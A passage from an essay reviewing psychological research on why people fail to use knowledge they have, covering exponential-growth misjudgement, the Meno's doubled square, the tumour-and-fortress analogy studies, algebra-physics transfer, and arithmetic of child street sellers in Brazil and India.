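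In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, one number for each year, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Nine out of ten people gave less than half the correct value. Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a simple model in which people respond roughly as if the true growth factor g were g^β, with β about 0.2 for most people. The model also includes a number for each person's willingness to give large answers. With g = 2.7 and β = 0.2, the series grows by only 22% a year and reaches about 400. For a patch that doubles every day, the same β would mean growth of 15% a day. With graphs, people did even worse, and β fell to about 0.04.

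Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, then reversed the series so that the numbers fell. For example, a series that starts 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 reaches 3 five years later. With falling series, β rose to between 0.5 and 0.7 for the typical student, and about a quarter of the students made accurate predictions. One reason may be that the large changes in a falling series come first, where people can see them. It also helps that the answer must lie in the small range between the last number and zero.

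To solve the lily pad problem, a person works in the easier direction, starting with a full lake and going back one day. Difficulty in seeing where a rising series leads is therefore a poor explanation for the answer 24.

In *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), Wagenaar and Timmers brought the task closer to the puzzle by replacing the numbers with a pond that filled up with duckweed. People watched the pond and predicted how long it would take to be covered. They still underestimated the growth, and seeing more stages of it made their predictions worse. The two psychologists reported the same effect with numbers in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). They presented growth from 3 to 148, as well as steeper growth, in three, five or seven numbers. Predictions from three numbers were about three times as high as predictions from seven. Wagenaar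 and Timmers think that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more numbers cover the same range.

None of these people knew the growth factor, however. They had to work it out from what they saw, in 20 or 30 seconds, and they mostly got it wrong. This shows that people are bad at noticing how fast something grows, but not yet that they misjudge doubling when they know something doubles.

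### Knowing that it doubles

Two experiments from March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading fast, come closer to settling this. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, 227 Swiss university students, none of them in mathematics or the sciences, imagined a country with 974 cases of a disease and estimated the number after 30 days by intuition, without a calculator. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other read that they doubled every three days, which is an equivalent rate. Ten doublings in 30 days give 974 × 1,024, or about a million cases. The median estimate was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second.

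Hearing about doublings helped a lot, but two-thirds of the second group still answered too low. Their median is exactly what 1,000 cases become after eight doublings. Perhaps the student who gave it rounded 974 up, doubled correctly and stopped two doublings early. That would be a mistake in applying the idea of doubling rather than a failure to use it. When cases doubled only every eight days, the median answer was slightly too high (15,000 instead of about 13,000), so people don't underestimate every process that doubles. Warning people about the error may not help much, because most students in both groups already expected the others to answer too low.

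Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetical errors about growth, which a calculator can prevent, from conceptual errors, which it can't. Losing count of the doublings is an arithmetical error. Answering 24 days is a conceptual one, since dividing 48 by 2 on a calculator still gives 24.

The other experiment from the pandemic comes from a series by Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They first asked Americans how many cases there had been on each of the past five days. The answers rose almost in a straight line, too high for the early days and too low for the last two, and on average people underestimated the growth by 46%. In a second study, three sentences of instruction made the answers more accurate. But the instructions included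 the fact that cases doubled every three days, which the comparison group was not given, so some of the improvement may have come from that fact.

The third study avoids this problem. Everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, and then estimated the number 15 days later. One group answered at once. The other first estimated four values along the way, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, although they had no more information, so people in the first group had evidently failed to use much of what they had read about doubling. The second group also became more willing to support social distancing.

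Wagenaar and Timmers had found earlier that predicting year by year instead of all at once made no difference. Both results can be right. Predicting year by year won't help people who have guessed too small a growth factor, because they will apply it at every step. But it can help those who know the right factor and haven't applied it five times, since they can do so once someone sets out the steps.

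### Did they have the solution?

Stating the needed facts is the least informative of the four tests here. Everyone who reads the puzzle has just learned that the patch doubles daily. The only other fact needed is that half of a doubled amount is the original amount, and hardly any adult would deny this if asked.

Hints could show more, but Meyer and Frederick tested them mainly on the bat-and-ball problem. For doubling, the closest experiment is the third study by Lammers and colleagues. Its intermediate steps added no facts, but they gave more help than a bare hint because they showed people how to use the fact they had. Telling people only that 24 is wrong in the lily pad problem would be a stricter test than the hint about 10 cents, because nobody gets from 24 to 47 by halving the first answer or adjusting it a little. A person who then changed her answer to 47 would almost certainly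 have thought about the doubling, and it would be fair to say that her knowledge had been inert.

A person can recognise the right answer by doubling once, since a lake that is half covered on day 47 is fully covered on day 48. But as with the bat and the ball, someone who is satisfied with the intuitive wrong answer, day 24, may not try this.

A pond that takes 60 days is too similar to serve as a new instance, since a person could pass by remembering to subtract one. A better question is when the lily pads covered a quarter of the lake. The answer is day 46, which neither subtracting one nor dividing the time by four will produce. Asking how large an epidemic will be after ten doublings tests a different ability. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with an advanced education in mathematics misjudge exponential growth, and many of them would presumably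 solve the lily pad problem at once. They can work backward from doubling to halving, but they still have no reliable sense of how large the numbers get.

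## The doubled square and the fortress: solutions just learned and not reused

People who answer 10 cents or 24 days learned the mathematics they need years ago, so some of them may have forgotten it. But people also fail to reuse solutions they learned a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call it transfer when someone uses a solution learned on one problem to solve another with the same structure. The oldest test case is a geometry lesson in the *Meno*, a dialogue Plato wrote in the early fourth century BC.

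### Socrates and the slave boy

In the dialogue, Meno doubts that anyone can look for what he doesn't know. He won't recognise it when he finds it, and if he already knows it, he has no reason to look. Socrates answers that the soul is immortal and learned everything before birth, so what people call learning is recollection. To demonstrate this, he questions one of Meno's slaves, a boy who speaks Greek but has never been taught geometry.

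Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says twice as long, but sides of 4 feet give an area of 16, four times the original. The right length must lie between 2 and 4, so the boy tries 3. This gives an area of 9 when he needs 8, and he admits that he doesn't know. No whole number or fraction would have worked, because the side is √8 feet, about 2.83, but Socrates had told him that he could point to the right line instead of giving a number.

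Socrates now puts together four copies of the original square to make the square with sides of 4 feet. He draws one diagonal across each copy, so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its copy into two triangles, each with an area of 2. The tilted square consists of one triangle from each copy, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8, and its side is the diagonal of the original square. Pythagoras's theorem gives the same result, since the diagonal d satisfies d² = 2² + 2² = 8. For a square with sides of any length s, d² = 2s², so the square on the diagonal always has twice the area.

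The boy's first answer is the same kind of mistake as answering 24 days for the half-covered lake. In a way he does transfer a solution, but it's the wrong one, because it works for quantities that grow in proportion and area doesn't grow in proportion to the side.

Socrates points out that he has only asked questions and that nobody ever taught the boy geometry. He concludes that the true opinions about the square were in the boy all along.

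The obvious objection is that Socrates' questions supplied the answer. The boy never thinks of the diagonal. Socrates draws it and asks whether it cuts each small square in half, and the boy agrees. Of the four tests, the boy has clearly passed only the easiest, recognising the right answer, which here takes little more than counting triangles. The solution followed from what he knew about counting and halving, but so did much other geometry he had never thought about.

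In Plato's defence, the boy gives up his two wrong answers because his own counting contradicts them, so he isn't only repeating what Socrates wants to hear. But this takes only the ability to follow a proof, which one can have without a previous life. Socrates also says that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, and that he will have knowledge only after someone has asked him the same things many times and in many ways. So by Plato's own account, the boy might well have failed if Socrates had rubbed out the drawing and asked about a square with sides of 3 feet.

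### The lesson repeated with students

In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) tried roughly this with educated adolescents and adults. *Neurosciences and the human person* describes the method. In one-to-one sessions with a teacher, 58 high school and college students answered 50 questions in Spanish and drew the figures with pen and paper. The script branched at each of the boy's mistakes, and students followed a branch only if they made the same mistake.

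Usually they did. They could have given any number of wrong answers to these questions, but the vast majority gave the same one as the boy. (Researchers have since put the doubled square to ChatGPT as well.)

After the last of the 50 questions, the students had to double a square of a different size. Almost half of them failed, even though all participants had themselves shown by the end of the lesson that the side of the double square is the diagonal of the original. The last three questions restate this in different ways. *Producing or reproducing reasoning?* (Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman, 2017) reports that, in this earlier work, half of the teenagers and almost a third of the adults failed.

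The objection to Plato looks right for the students who failed. They had reached the right answer by the end of the lesson but had learned only a fact about one drawing. The students who succeeded had heard the same questions but learned something that applied to other squares. So whether the questions supplied the answer may vary from person to person, depending on what each did with them.

The 2017 study gave the lesson in a classroom at a summer science camp in Patagonia. One class of 41 teenagers had a 40-minute lesson based on the dialogue and wrote down their answers to 23 questions, while a control class of 40 did a quiet activity. Candiotto warns in *Socratic dialogue* that modern revivals of Socratic teaching are not free of anachronism, and a silent class writing answers does differ from Plato's conversation. Even so, the results were much the same as before. When the students then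 had to double another 2 × 2 square, 57% of the trained class succeeded and nobody in the control class did. The 57% may slightly overstate the lesson's success, because Goldin and colleagues left out nine trained students who could not answer its last question.

The control class scored zero, although the students were 14- to 17-year-olds at a science camp and many had presumably met Pythagoras's theorem, which gives the answer in one line. If so, the theorem was another piece of inert knowledge. But Goldin and colleagues did not count answers that gave a square root without explaining it, so a few students may have known that the side was √8 without getting credit.

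Eight further problems tested how much the trained students had learned. In one, a square pool has a tree just outside each corner, and its owner wants to double its area without cutting down any trees. The solution is to tilt the new pool so that its sides run through the corners of the old one. The students who had doubled the square could also use the diagonal on other problems about area, whereas the rest seem to have learned nothing from the lesson. However, the successful students may have been better at geometry to begin with.

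A student who failed might have understood the diagonal but not thought to use it again, or might never have understood why it worked. Telling the student that the earlier lesson was relevant could show which. Psychologists had already given such a hint in work with a medical problem and a story about a fortress.

### The tumour and the fortress

The medical problem comes from the psychologist Karl Duncker, whose work on it appeared in English in 1945. A patient has an inoperable malignant stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour if they reached it all at once, but would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. How can a doctor destroy the tumour with the rays and spare the healthy tissue?

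A good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour at once from different directions. Suppose it takes 10 units of radiation to destroy the tumour and healthy tissue can stand 2. Five rays of 2 units each will work, because they add up to 10 only where they meet. Radiotherapists use much the same idea when they move the source of radiation around the patient. But few people think of it by themselves. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found it, and he had prompted both.

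Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story that contains the solution in another form. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country, with roads leading out from it like spokes. He needs his whole army for the attack, but only small groups can cross the mined roads safely. He divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once. The army corresponds to the rays, the fortress to the tumour and the small groups to the weak rays.

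Their first experiments showed that people can use the story when they know they should. Ten students read it, kept it in front of them and tried to use it on the tumour problem while thinking aloud. All ten thought of the converging rays, though three needed a reminder to go back to the story. None of the ten students without a story thought of them. In a larger experiment with printed booklets, 76% of the students who read the story found at least the main idea, compared with 8% of those without one. The figure was 49% for students who read a different story, in which the general divides his troops in the same way but does it so that the whole country can see a parade.

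The later experiments removed the two aids. Students memorised the fortress story for what looked like a memory test, then tried the tumour problem without the text. As a hint, some were told only that one of the stories they had read might help.

| How students met the story | No fortress story | Story without hint | Story with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in a booklet | 8% of 50 | – | 76% of 47 |
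| Memorised with two other stories | – | 20% of 15 | 92% of 12 |
| Memorised alone | 10% of 10 | 43% of 37 | 76% of the same 37 |

The 20% is probably too high. It represents three students, two of whom found only part of the solution and said they had not considered using the stories. The 43% includes two students who solved the problem before they read the story.

Gick and Holyoak continued this work in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983). Across the two series of experiments, about 10% of people solved the tumour problem without help, and about 30% solved it after reading the story. In a typical experiment, about 75% solved it when they were also given a hint. A later replication by Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that students did significantly better with the hint.

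### Why the hint matters

A student who has memorised the fortress story may still fail the tumour problem because she has forgotten the story, because she remembers it but can't work out what it implies for rays, or because she could work this out but doesn't notice that the story is relevant. The hint helps to tell these causes apart.

Gick and Holyoak divided the story into 43 short statements, and students in both groups recalled about 33 on average, so forgetting can't explain the difference between 20% and 92%. They had assigned students to the groups at random, and nearly everyone with the hint succeeded, so most of the students without it must also have been able to use the story to solve the problem. When asked afterwards, 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories.

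When students memorised only the story, the same 37 people tried the problem before and after the hint. Sixteen solved it before the hint, another 12 solved it only after, and 9 never did. The 12 clearly had inert knowledge, because they had just written the story down from memory and needed only to hear that it was useful. The 9 could perhaps recite the story equally well, but they lacked the solution to the tumour problem, or at least couldn't get to it from the story in the time they had.

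The hint told students only that one of the earlier stories was relevant. This made the problem easier by narrowing the search from everything they had ever learned to three short texts, which they could try in turn. Gick and Holyoak acknowledge that trying each possibility would be impractical in everyday life. But the hint did not say which story to use or mention dividing anything or attacking from several sides, so the students still had to work out that the doctor should do to the rays what the general did to his army.

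The students without a hint were in a similar position to Dienes's child, who knew the family game but nothing about the cube. They knew the story about the general, but it couldn't help them with the medical problem until they saw the parallel. The experiment shows that seeing the parallel was the main difficulty, since most students could work out the details within minutes once they knew there was one.

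Telling people that 10 cents is wrong helped only about one in five with the bat-and-ball problem. Most people who fail the tumour problem after memorising the story need much less help. However, the hints differ, because people told that 10 cents is wrong must still find another answer, while the hint for the tumour problem points them to a solution they have already read.

The effect also occurs when people learn a list of word pairs instead of a long story. In another of Duncker's problems, the task is to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and use it as a shelf. In one experiment, people memorised a list of word pairs that included "candle" and "box" before trying the problem. Those who were told that one of the pairs was relevant solved it more often than people who had not seen a list, but those who were not told this did no better.

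People may not notice the connection because a memory test makes them attend to the wording of a story instead of its general idea. Or they may assume that separate tasks in an experiment are unrelated, which is usually sensible. Gick and Holyoak tried to make the connection easier to see by having 20 of the students work on the tumour problem, memorise the story, and then return to the problem. Just over a third of them found the solution on their return, about as many as when the story came first.

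Using an old solution also has risks. In the booklet experiment, 28% of the students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2% of those who had read about the fortress did. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and many suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. These students were three times as likely as the others to suggest spreading the radiation over time, which would not help because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour.

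### Progressions and accelerating trains

The fortress story is hardly mathematics, and students encountered it only once. Bassok and Holyoak's *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics* (1989) studied transfer between two topics that schools teach at length, usually in different classes.

The algebra topic was arithmetic progressions, sequences that change by the same amount at every step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15. If the first term is a₁ and the step is d, the nth term is aₙ = a₁ + (n − 1)d, and the first n terms add up to n(a₁ + aₙ)/2. The physics topic was motion with constant acceleration. If a body starts at speed v₀ and gains a metres per second every second, its speed after t seconds is v₀ + at, and the distance it has covered is t times the average of its first and last speeds. The two sets of equations are practically the same. For example, a boy's weekly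 allowance that starts at 50 cents and rises by 25 cents every birthday follows the same pattern as the speed of a train with constant acceleration.

In the first experiment, six able ninth-graders studied the algebra and six studied the physics, until each could solve every problem on a test. The next day, they heard that they were about to start a new topic and tried three problems from the subject they had not studied. Bassok and Holyoak looked at whether the students used the equations they had just learned.

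The algebra students used what they had learned on 13 of their 18 physics problems, and all six did so at least once. They treated the problems as routine, and their comments gave no sign that they found the topic unfamiliar. The physics students used their equations on only 2 of 18 algebra problems, and the same student did so both times. They still remembered the equations, since they used them on 16 of 18 physics problems shortly afterwards.

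Most of the physics students' answers were still right. They added the terms one by one, or worked out the number of increases and multiplied, but the arithmetic took longer. On a problem about the total length of nine metal rods, for example, the physics students averaged nearly 4 minutes, while the algebra students needed about 2 for the matching physics problem. The answers alone would not have shown that the students knew a better method and didn't use it.

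Conversely, people can think of the right method and still apply it incorrectly. In one problem, a train is travelling at 30 metres per second at the beginning of the third second and gains 5 metres per second every second. An algebra student who was asked for its speed at the end of the ninth second saw at once that this was a progression, took n to be 7 and got 30 + 6 × 5 = 60. The right answer is 65, because seven seconds pass and the speed increases seven times. The student counted the seconds as terms, but the progression has eight terms, the starting speed and the speed after each increase. Bassok and Holyoak accepted miscounts of this sort as slips, which is reasonable if the question is whether people think of the right method.

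The only physics student who made the connection did so gradually. On a problem about a tree that grows by the same amount each month, she said it was "something like acceleration", compared the tree's first diameter to a starting speed, and decided to try the formula without proof that it would work. On the next problem, she spoke of "the first amount" instead. She seems to have been forming the general idea that the algebra students had learned from the start.

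Bassok and Holyoak explain the asymmetry by what students learn to ignore in each subject. After years of algebra word problems about marbles and savings accounts, students have learned that the story does not matter. In physics it matters because the equations are about speeds and distances, and multiplying an acceleration by a time gives a speed only if the units are right. A physics student who does not apply these equations to a problem about a tree is following a rule that works well in physics.

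Two more experiments support this explanation. In one, some college students learned about progressions only from examples about money or people, and others only from examples about motion. They then used the equations on 75% to 85% of problems with unfamiliar content, so learning from examples about motion did not in itself stop students from applying the equations elsewhere. However, only 22 of the 89 students on the course attended all four sessions, and they may have been the keener ones. In the other experiment, students trained in algebra read an introduction to speed and acceleration before they tried the physics problems. Reading it made them less likely to use the progression equations, which they applied to 35% of the problems, compared with 59% in the groups that had not read it.

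But none of the students received a hint, and Bassok and Holyoak say they don't know whether the physics students could have used their equations if someone had pointed out the connection. The one student who noticed the connection succeeded, which suggests that some of the others could have too. The physics students had the method for physics problems, but until someone tests such students with a hint, we can't tell whether they also had it, unused, for problems about trees and metal rods.

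People's beliefs about a task can also keep them from using what they know, even within a single subject. Bassok and Holyoak cite work by Alan Schoenfeld on students who could reason deductively when a geometry problem asked for a proof. When a problem asked them to construct a figure, they didn't reason deductively, because they believed constructions called for trial and error.

### What makes transfer more likely

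In their 1983 paper, Gick and Holyoak found that making the structure of a single story clearer did little to help people notice the same structure in a later problem. They asked people to summarise the story, told them the principle behind it, or added a diagram.

Comparing two stories worked better. When people read two stories with the same kind of solution and described how they were alike, some mentioned the essential points (such as several weak forces converging on one target) and others only superficial ones. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that the better the description, the more likely people were to solve the tumour problem, both before and after a hint. This correlation probably arises partly because people who are good at describing what stories have in common are also good at seeing what a story has in common with a problem.

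The case for comparison also has support beyond that correlation. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) cite half a dozen studies in its favor and call it the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. They explain that seeing two examples side by side draws attention to the relations they share. A general and a firefighter who sprays a blaze from all sides have little in common except how they solve their problem, so someone describing how they are alike almost has to mention it.

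Stating the principle can also help if people see it at work. Bassok and Holyoak describe an experiment in which training in formal logic alone did little to help people solve unfamiliar problems, but adding a few examples enabled them to apply it to new content. In another experiment, instruction in basic statistical principles carried over to problems that looked different. Bassok and Holyoak's own algebra students had both the general equations and worked examples. The single story with a stated principle may therefore have failed because one example was too few, or because a sentence about converging forces is much less to learn than a chapter of algebra with exercises.

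This fits the lesson on the square fairly well, since all 50 questions are about one drawing and the argument never appears in a general form. Asking the students to double a second square and compare the two drawings would improve the lesson and come closer to what Socrates said the boy still needed.

### Whether the laboratory understates transfer

Bassok and Holyoak end by criticizing psychologists for concluding that transfer between dissimilar problems is almost always hard to obtain, when many had looked for it under the most difficult conditions, after a single isolated example. Students who learn a method properly, as the algebra students did, transfer it readily. Even the well-known failure of novices to solve slightly altered algebra problems may show only that they had not learned much.

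This is a fair point against general pessimism about education, but some features of the experiments make transfer easier than it is elsewhere. Catrambone and Holyoak note that in most studies people try the new problem immediately after the examples, with little change of setting. Outside the experiments, someone may need an idea from a lecture three years later at work. The wording of the physics problems also helped the algebra students, because it mentioned steady increases much as their own problems did. Bassok and Holyoak suggest that a novice could succeed simply by trying the progression equations whenever a quantity rises steadily. They add that students find it harder to apply such methods to realistic problems, where no keyword indicates the equation.

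Experiments may also miss transfer because experimenters usually count it only from the example they provide. One of the students who read the fortress story said that he had been thinking about the solution the night before. He remembered an advertisement about expensive light bulbs whose broken filaments a company repaired with lasers. The beams came from different angles, passed harmlessly through the glass and fused the filament where they met. He also saw the parallel with the fortress when asked, so it is unclear which of the two gave him the idea. If he had been in the group without a story and had used the light bulb to solve the problem, the experimenters would have counted him as solving it without any analogy.

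## Arithmetic at the market stall and at the school desk

Bassok and Holyoak's physics students rarely used their equations on algebra problems, but they had studied those equations in only one subject. Children who sell in the street and also go to school practise arithmetic in both places, often for years, yet many still do far better in one place than in the other.

### Five young sellers in Recife

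Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, studied four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who worked as street sellers in Recife in north-eastern Brazil. One had a year of schooling and another had eight. The researchers came to the stalls as customers and asked what purchases would cost or how much change they should get, and then how the child had worked it out.

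Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal pencil-and-paper test, with questions taken from calculations that child had already done correctly at the stall. Some were short word problems, such as how much Maria pays for a number of bananas, and the others were bare sums such as 105 + 105. The children correctly answered 98.2% of the 63 questions at the stall, but only 73.7% of the 61 word problems and 36.8% of the 38 bare sums.

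The children always did the stall problems first, so practice should have helped them on the formal test. Carraher and colleagues altered some of the sums, for example by turning 500 − 385 into 385 + 115, but the children did about as well on these as on the unaltered ones. With only five children, the difference between the stall and the word problems could be chance, but the difference between the stall and the bare sums probably isn't.

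### The price of ten coconuts

Brazilian third-graders learn to multiply by ten by putting a zero on the end. M., a 12-year-old third-grader who sold coconuts for 35 cruzeiros each, did something else when a customer asked for ten:

1. Three coconuts cost 105.
2. Three more make 210.
3. That leaves four. Three of them bring the total to 315.
4. The last one makes 350.

In symbols, this is

10 × 35 = (3 + 3 + 3 + 1) × 35 = 105 + 105 + 105 + 35 = 350.

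M. may have known the price of three coconuts from earlier sales, but still had to work out the rest. The calculation relies on the distributive law, (a + b) × c = a × c + b × c for any numbers a, b and c. For a seller, this means that the total price is the same whether the coconuts are counted in several small groups or one large one. M. never mentioned the law, but the price would have been wrong if the law were false.

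This is a good example of knowledge that guides action without being stated. In Perner and Dienes's terms, M. explicitly represents numbers of coconuts and their prices. The law remains implicit because the steps make sense only if it holds, but nothing M. said expresses it.

Getting totals that obey the distributive law doesn't by itself show knowledge of algebra, since a cash register does the same. But M. also chose groups to suit the order. For four coconuts, M. took the price of three, added 30 and then 5, and got 140. A nine-year-old priced 12 lemons at 5 cruzeiros each by taking them out in pairs and counting 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60. An 11-year-old priced six kilos of watermelon at 50 cruzeiros a kilo by counting 100 for every two kilos. These children seem to have known more than a list of prices. The interviews don't show whether they could have put the law into words, because the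 interviewers asked how they had got their answers, not why the method worked.

M. broke the same law on paper. Given 35 × 4, M. said that 4 times 5 is 20, carried the 2, added it to the 3 to make 5, multiplied that by 4 to get 20, and wrote 200. The school method multiplies before adding the carried digit, so 4 × 3 = 12, and 12 + 2 = 14, which gives 140. Adding the 2 too early gives the same total as charging 50 cruzeiros for each coconut. M. had priced four coconuts correctly at the stall, so if M. had a general grasp of the law that was available on any occasion, it should have exposed the mistake.

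The nine-year-old made similar mistakes. At the stall, the child worked out the price of three coconuts at 40 cruzeiros each as "40, 80, 120", but on paper got 70 for 40 × 3 by adding the 4 and the 3. That price is too low, since two coconuts already cost 80. Carraher and colleagues saw no sign that the children checked whether their written answers made sense for the problem.

### Larger tests in Kolkata and Delhi

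Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (*Nature*, 2025). They studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren in Delhi who did not sell at markets.

Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods from each child. They might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15. The potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, so the child had to charge 37 rupees and give 163 in change for a 200-rupee note. If the child got the price wrong, the customer asked for it again. With this second chance, 95% to 98% of the 201 children in Kolkata were right on each of three purchases. In Delhi, where the researchers recruited 400 children, the figures were 96% to 99%.

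The odd quantities made it unlikely that the children had memorised the prices. As a further check, Banerjee and colleagues asked about imaginary sales. In Kolkata, where both the goods and the prices were new, 52% of answers were right. In Delhi, 96% of the children could price the goods they sold at the usual price, and 88% could do so at a new price, which a child who had only learned a price list could not have done. The share fell to 69% when a second item was added, and it was 61% for two goods sold in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight.

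Other people's help doesn't explain the results either. During the real sales in Delhi, one child used a calculator, 2% got help from someone at the stall, and none wrote anything down.

The same children then took a standard Indian test of school arithmetic. About half (54% in Kolkata and 51% in Delhi) could subtract one two-digit number from another on paper. Only 32% in Kolkata and 15% in Delhi could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. In Kolkata, only 13% had left school before the end of grade 4, when pupils learn division, so few had missed the relevant lessons. Offering some of the Delhi children 10 rupees for each right answer made no difference.

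These comparisons probably overstate the gap. In Delhi, the researchers accepted market prices up to 5 rupees off because Indian shopkeepers commonly round, whereas long division has one right answer. Market sellers also rarely need long division.

Subtraction is a better comparison, because every sale ended with change, but even here a seller can find the answer without subtracting. One of the children in Recife had to give change from 500 cruzeiros for a purchase of 80 and said "80, 90, 100, 420". The child counted up from 80 to 100, which makes 20, then added the 400 needed to reach 500, and so got the same answer as 500 − 80.

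The closest comparison comes from a later round in Delhi, where children answered spoken addition and multiplication problems that used the same numbers in two versions, one bare and one about something concrete. Working children got 64% of the bare problems right and 72% of the concrete ones. Duflo, an economist on the study, told The Hechinger Report that market children are "really not able to go from street math to formal math". That seems too strong for addition and multiplication, since the working children solved nearly two-thirds of the bare problems.

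### Schoolchildren behind a pretend stall

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether pupils could use school arithmetic at a market. They set up pretend stalls in Delhi classrooms, with plastic goods and money, and asked 200 pupils from grades 8 and 9 to serve customers. A later group of 271 pupils from grades 7 and 8 tried a story problem that should feel familiar to both sellers and pupils. In it, a boy named Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market and buys 450 grams of peas at 100 rupees a kilo and 200 grams of tomatoes at 90 rupees a kilo. How much money does he have left? The peas cost 45 rupees and the tomatoes 18, so he has 137 left. Nobody was allowed to use pen and paper for this problem.

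| Task in Delhi | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales (real for the sellers, pretend for the pupils) | 96% to 99% | 51% to 69% |
| Imaginary sales, average of five | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, later groups | 45% | 59% |
| Vishal's shopping, later groups | 36% | 1% |

Schoolchildren and market children both have trouble transferring their arithmetic, but not in the same way. Duflo told MIT News that the school kids "do worse when you go from an abstract problem to a concrete problem", and that the market kids do the opposite. But with paper and plenty of time, the pupils were excellent at imaginary sales, and better than the real sellers. When the researchers gave them spoken problems with the same numbers, they did only slightly worse on the concrete version (73% right) than on the bare one (78%). They did much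 worse when they had to run a stall, and worst when they couldn't write. In a second pretend market, with a four-minute limit and no paper, only 10% gave the right change.

Their scrap paper suggests why. In the first group, pupils wrote down an average of 102 numbers and 22 operations. Some turned 24 × 8 into a column of eight 24s, and others made tally marks and counted them. These methods can work on paper, but hardly anyone could use them in their head while also keeping track of peas, tomatoes and change.

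The pupils' trouble at the first stall is harder to interpret, because they had paper there and no time limit. Banerjee and colleagues can't rule out that the game distracted them. The two groups also differed in more than selling experience. The pupils in the first group were on average a full grade ahead of the sellers, and children who work at a market may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Incentives do not seem to explain the results, since letting pupils in the later group exchange right answers for gifts didn't improve their scores.

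### Thirty-one buses, remainder twelve

Pupils taking a national assessment in the United States had to work out how many buses were needed to carry 1,128 soldiers if each bus held 36. Thirty-one full buses carry 1,116 soldiers and leave 12 behind, so the answer is 32. Many pupils divided correctly but answered "31 remainder 12".

Unlike M., who got 200 through a mistake in arithmetic, these pupils calculated correctly but did not relate the result back to the buses. They surely knew that nobody can hire part of a bus. A seller who gave a customer such an answer would have had to explain it immediately.

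The Colorado Department of Education attributes pupils' main difficulty with word problems to a "suspension of sense-making", a phrase it takes from Schoenfeld and others. Many pupils look for simple arithmetic that will produce an answer, whether or not the answer makes sense. But some may have understood the situation and written the remainder because that is how division exercises end. They would then have been mistaken about the task, much like Schoenfeld's geometry students, who thought constructions called for trial and error.

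Banerjee and colleagues cite a more recent case, a 2023 survey in India in which pupils were told how many purifying tablets to use in a small pot of water and had to say how many a larger pot needed. Of those in grades 11 and 12 who could solve a bare division problem, 35% got this wrong. The question was harder than the one about buses because pupils had to work out for themselves which calculation to do.

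### Notation, separate skills or one skill in the wrong format

Not understanding the notation can't be the main reason the sellers fail at school arithmetic, because they did no better when someone read the problems aloud. In Kolkata, only 3% solved a spoken division problem and 43% solved spoken subtractions, which was worse than on paper. In Delhi, 11% solved spoken division and 15% solved written division. M. also read 35 × 4 correctly and then multiplied wrongly. Spoken numbers are harder to remember, so the spoken results don't rule out that notation causes some of the difficulty.

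Perhaps the children have two separate skills, one for the market and one for school. The best evidence is a comparison of working children in Delhi who still attended school with those who had left. Those in school did almost twice as well on bare arithmetic problems, but no better on the problem about Vishal's shopping. Schooling seems to have improved only the school skill, though children who stay in school may differ in other ways from those who leave.

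However, the two skills overlap. *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, an article by Saxe from the late 1980s, reports that child sellers who have been to school use limited parts of school mathematics in their trade. In Delhi, 4% of the working children used pen and paper to price goods from their own stall. The share rose to 41% for two goods sold in an unfamiliar way, and to 58% for written school exercises.

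The child in Recife who had counted out the change wrote 130 for 420 + 80 on paper, but corrected the answer aloud within a minute. When the interviewer asked how the child had got 130, the child began again, "100, 200", and paused. The interviewer took 200 as the final answer, but the child said it was wrong and gave 500. Carraher and colleagues think the child had put 20 and 80 together to make 100 and was adding the remaining hundreds. If they are right, the child used a market method to solve a school sum after failing with the school method.

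This suggests the remaining explanation, that the children have one skill and whether they use it depends on the format of the problem. If so, they should do worse as problems look less like ordinary sales, and they did. The later problems in Delhi also had more steps, which could explain most of the decline there, but the fall from 96% to 88% came from changing only the price.

Carraher and colleagues doubt that real goods make the arithmetic itself easier. As they point out, nothing about a coconut helps anyone discover that three of them cost 105. They think the format matters because children reason about quantities at the stall and manipulate symbols at the desk. Banerjee and colleagues likewise suspect that working children fail at bare problems because they fall back on school procedures that they never properly learned. A bare sum would then be a little like the lily pad puzzle, in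 which a familiar but unsuitable method comes to mind before a better one. (The school procedure is a perfectly good method for those who have mastered it, and for large numbers it is much better than adding coconuts three at a time.)

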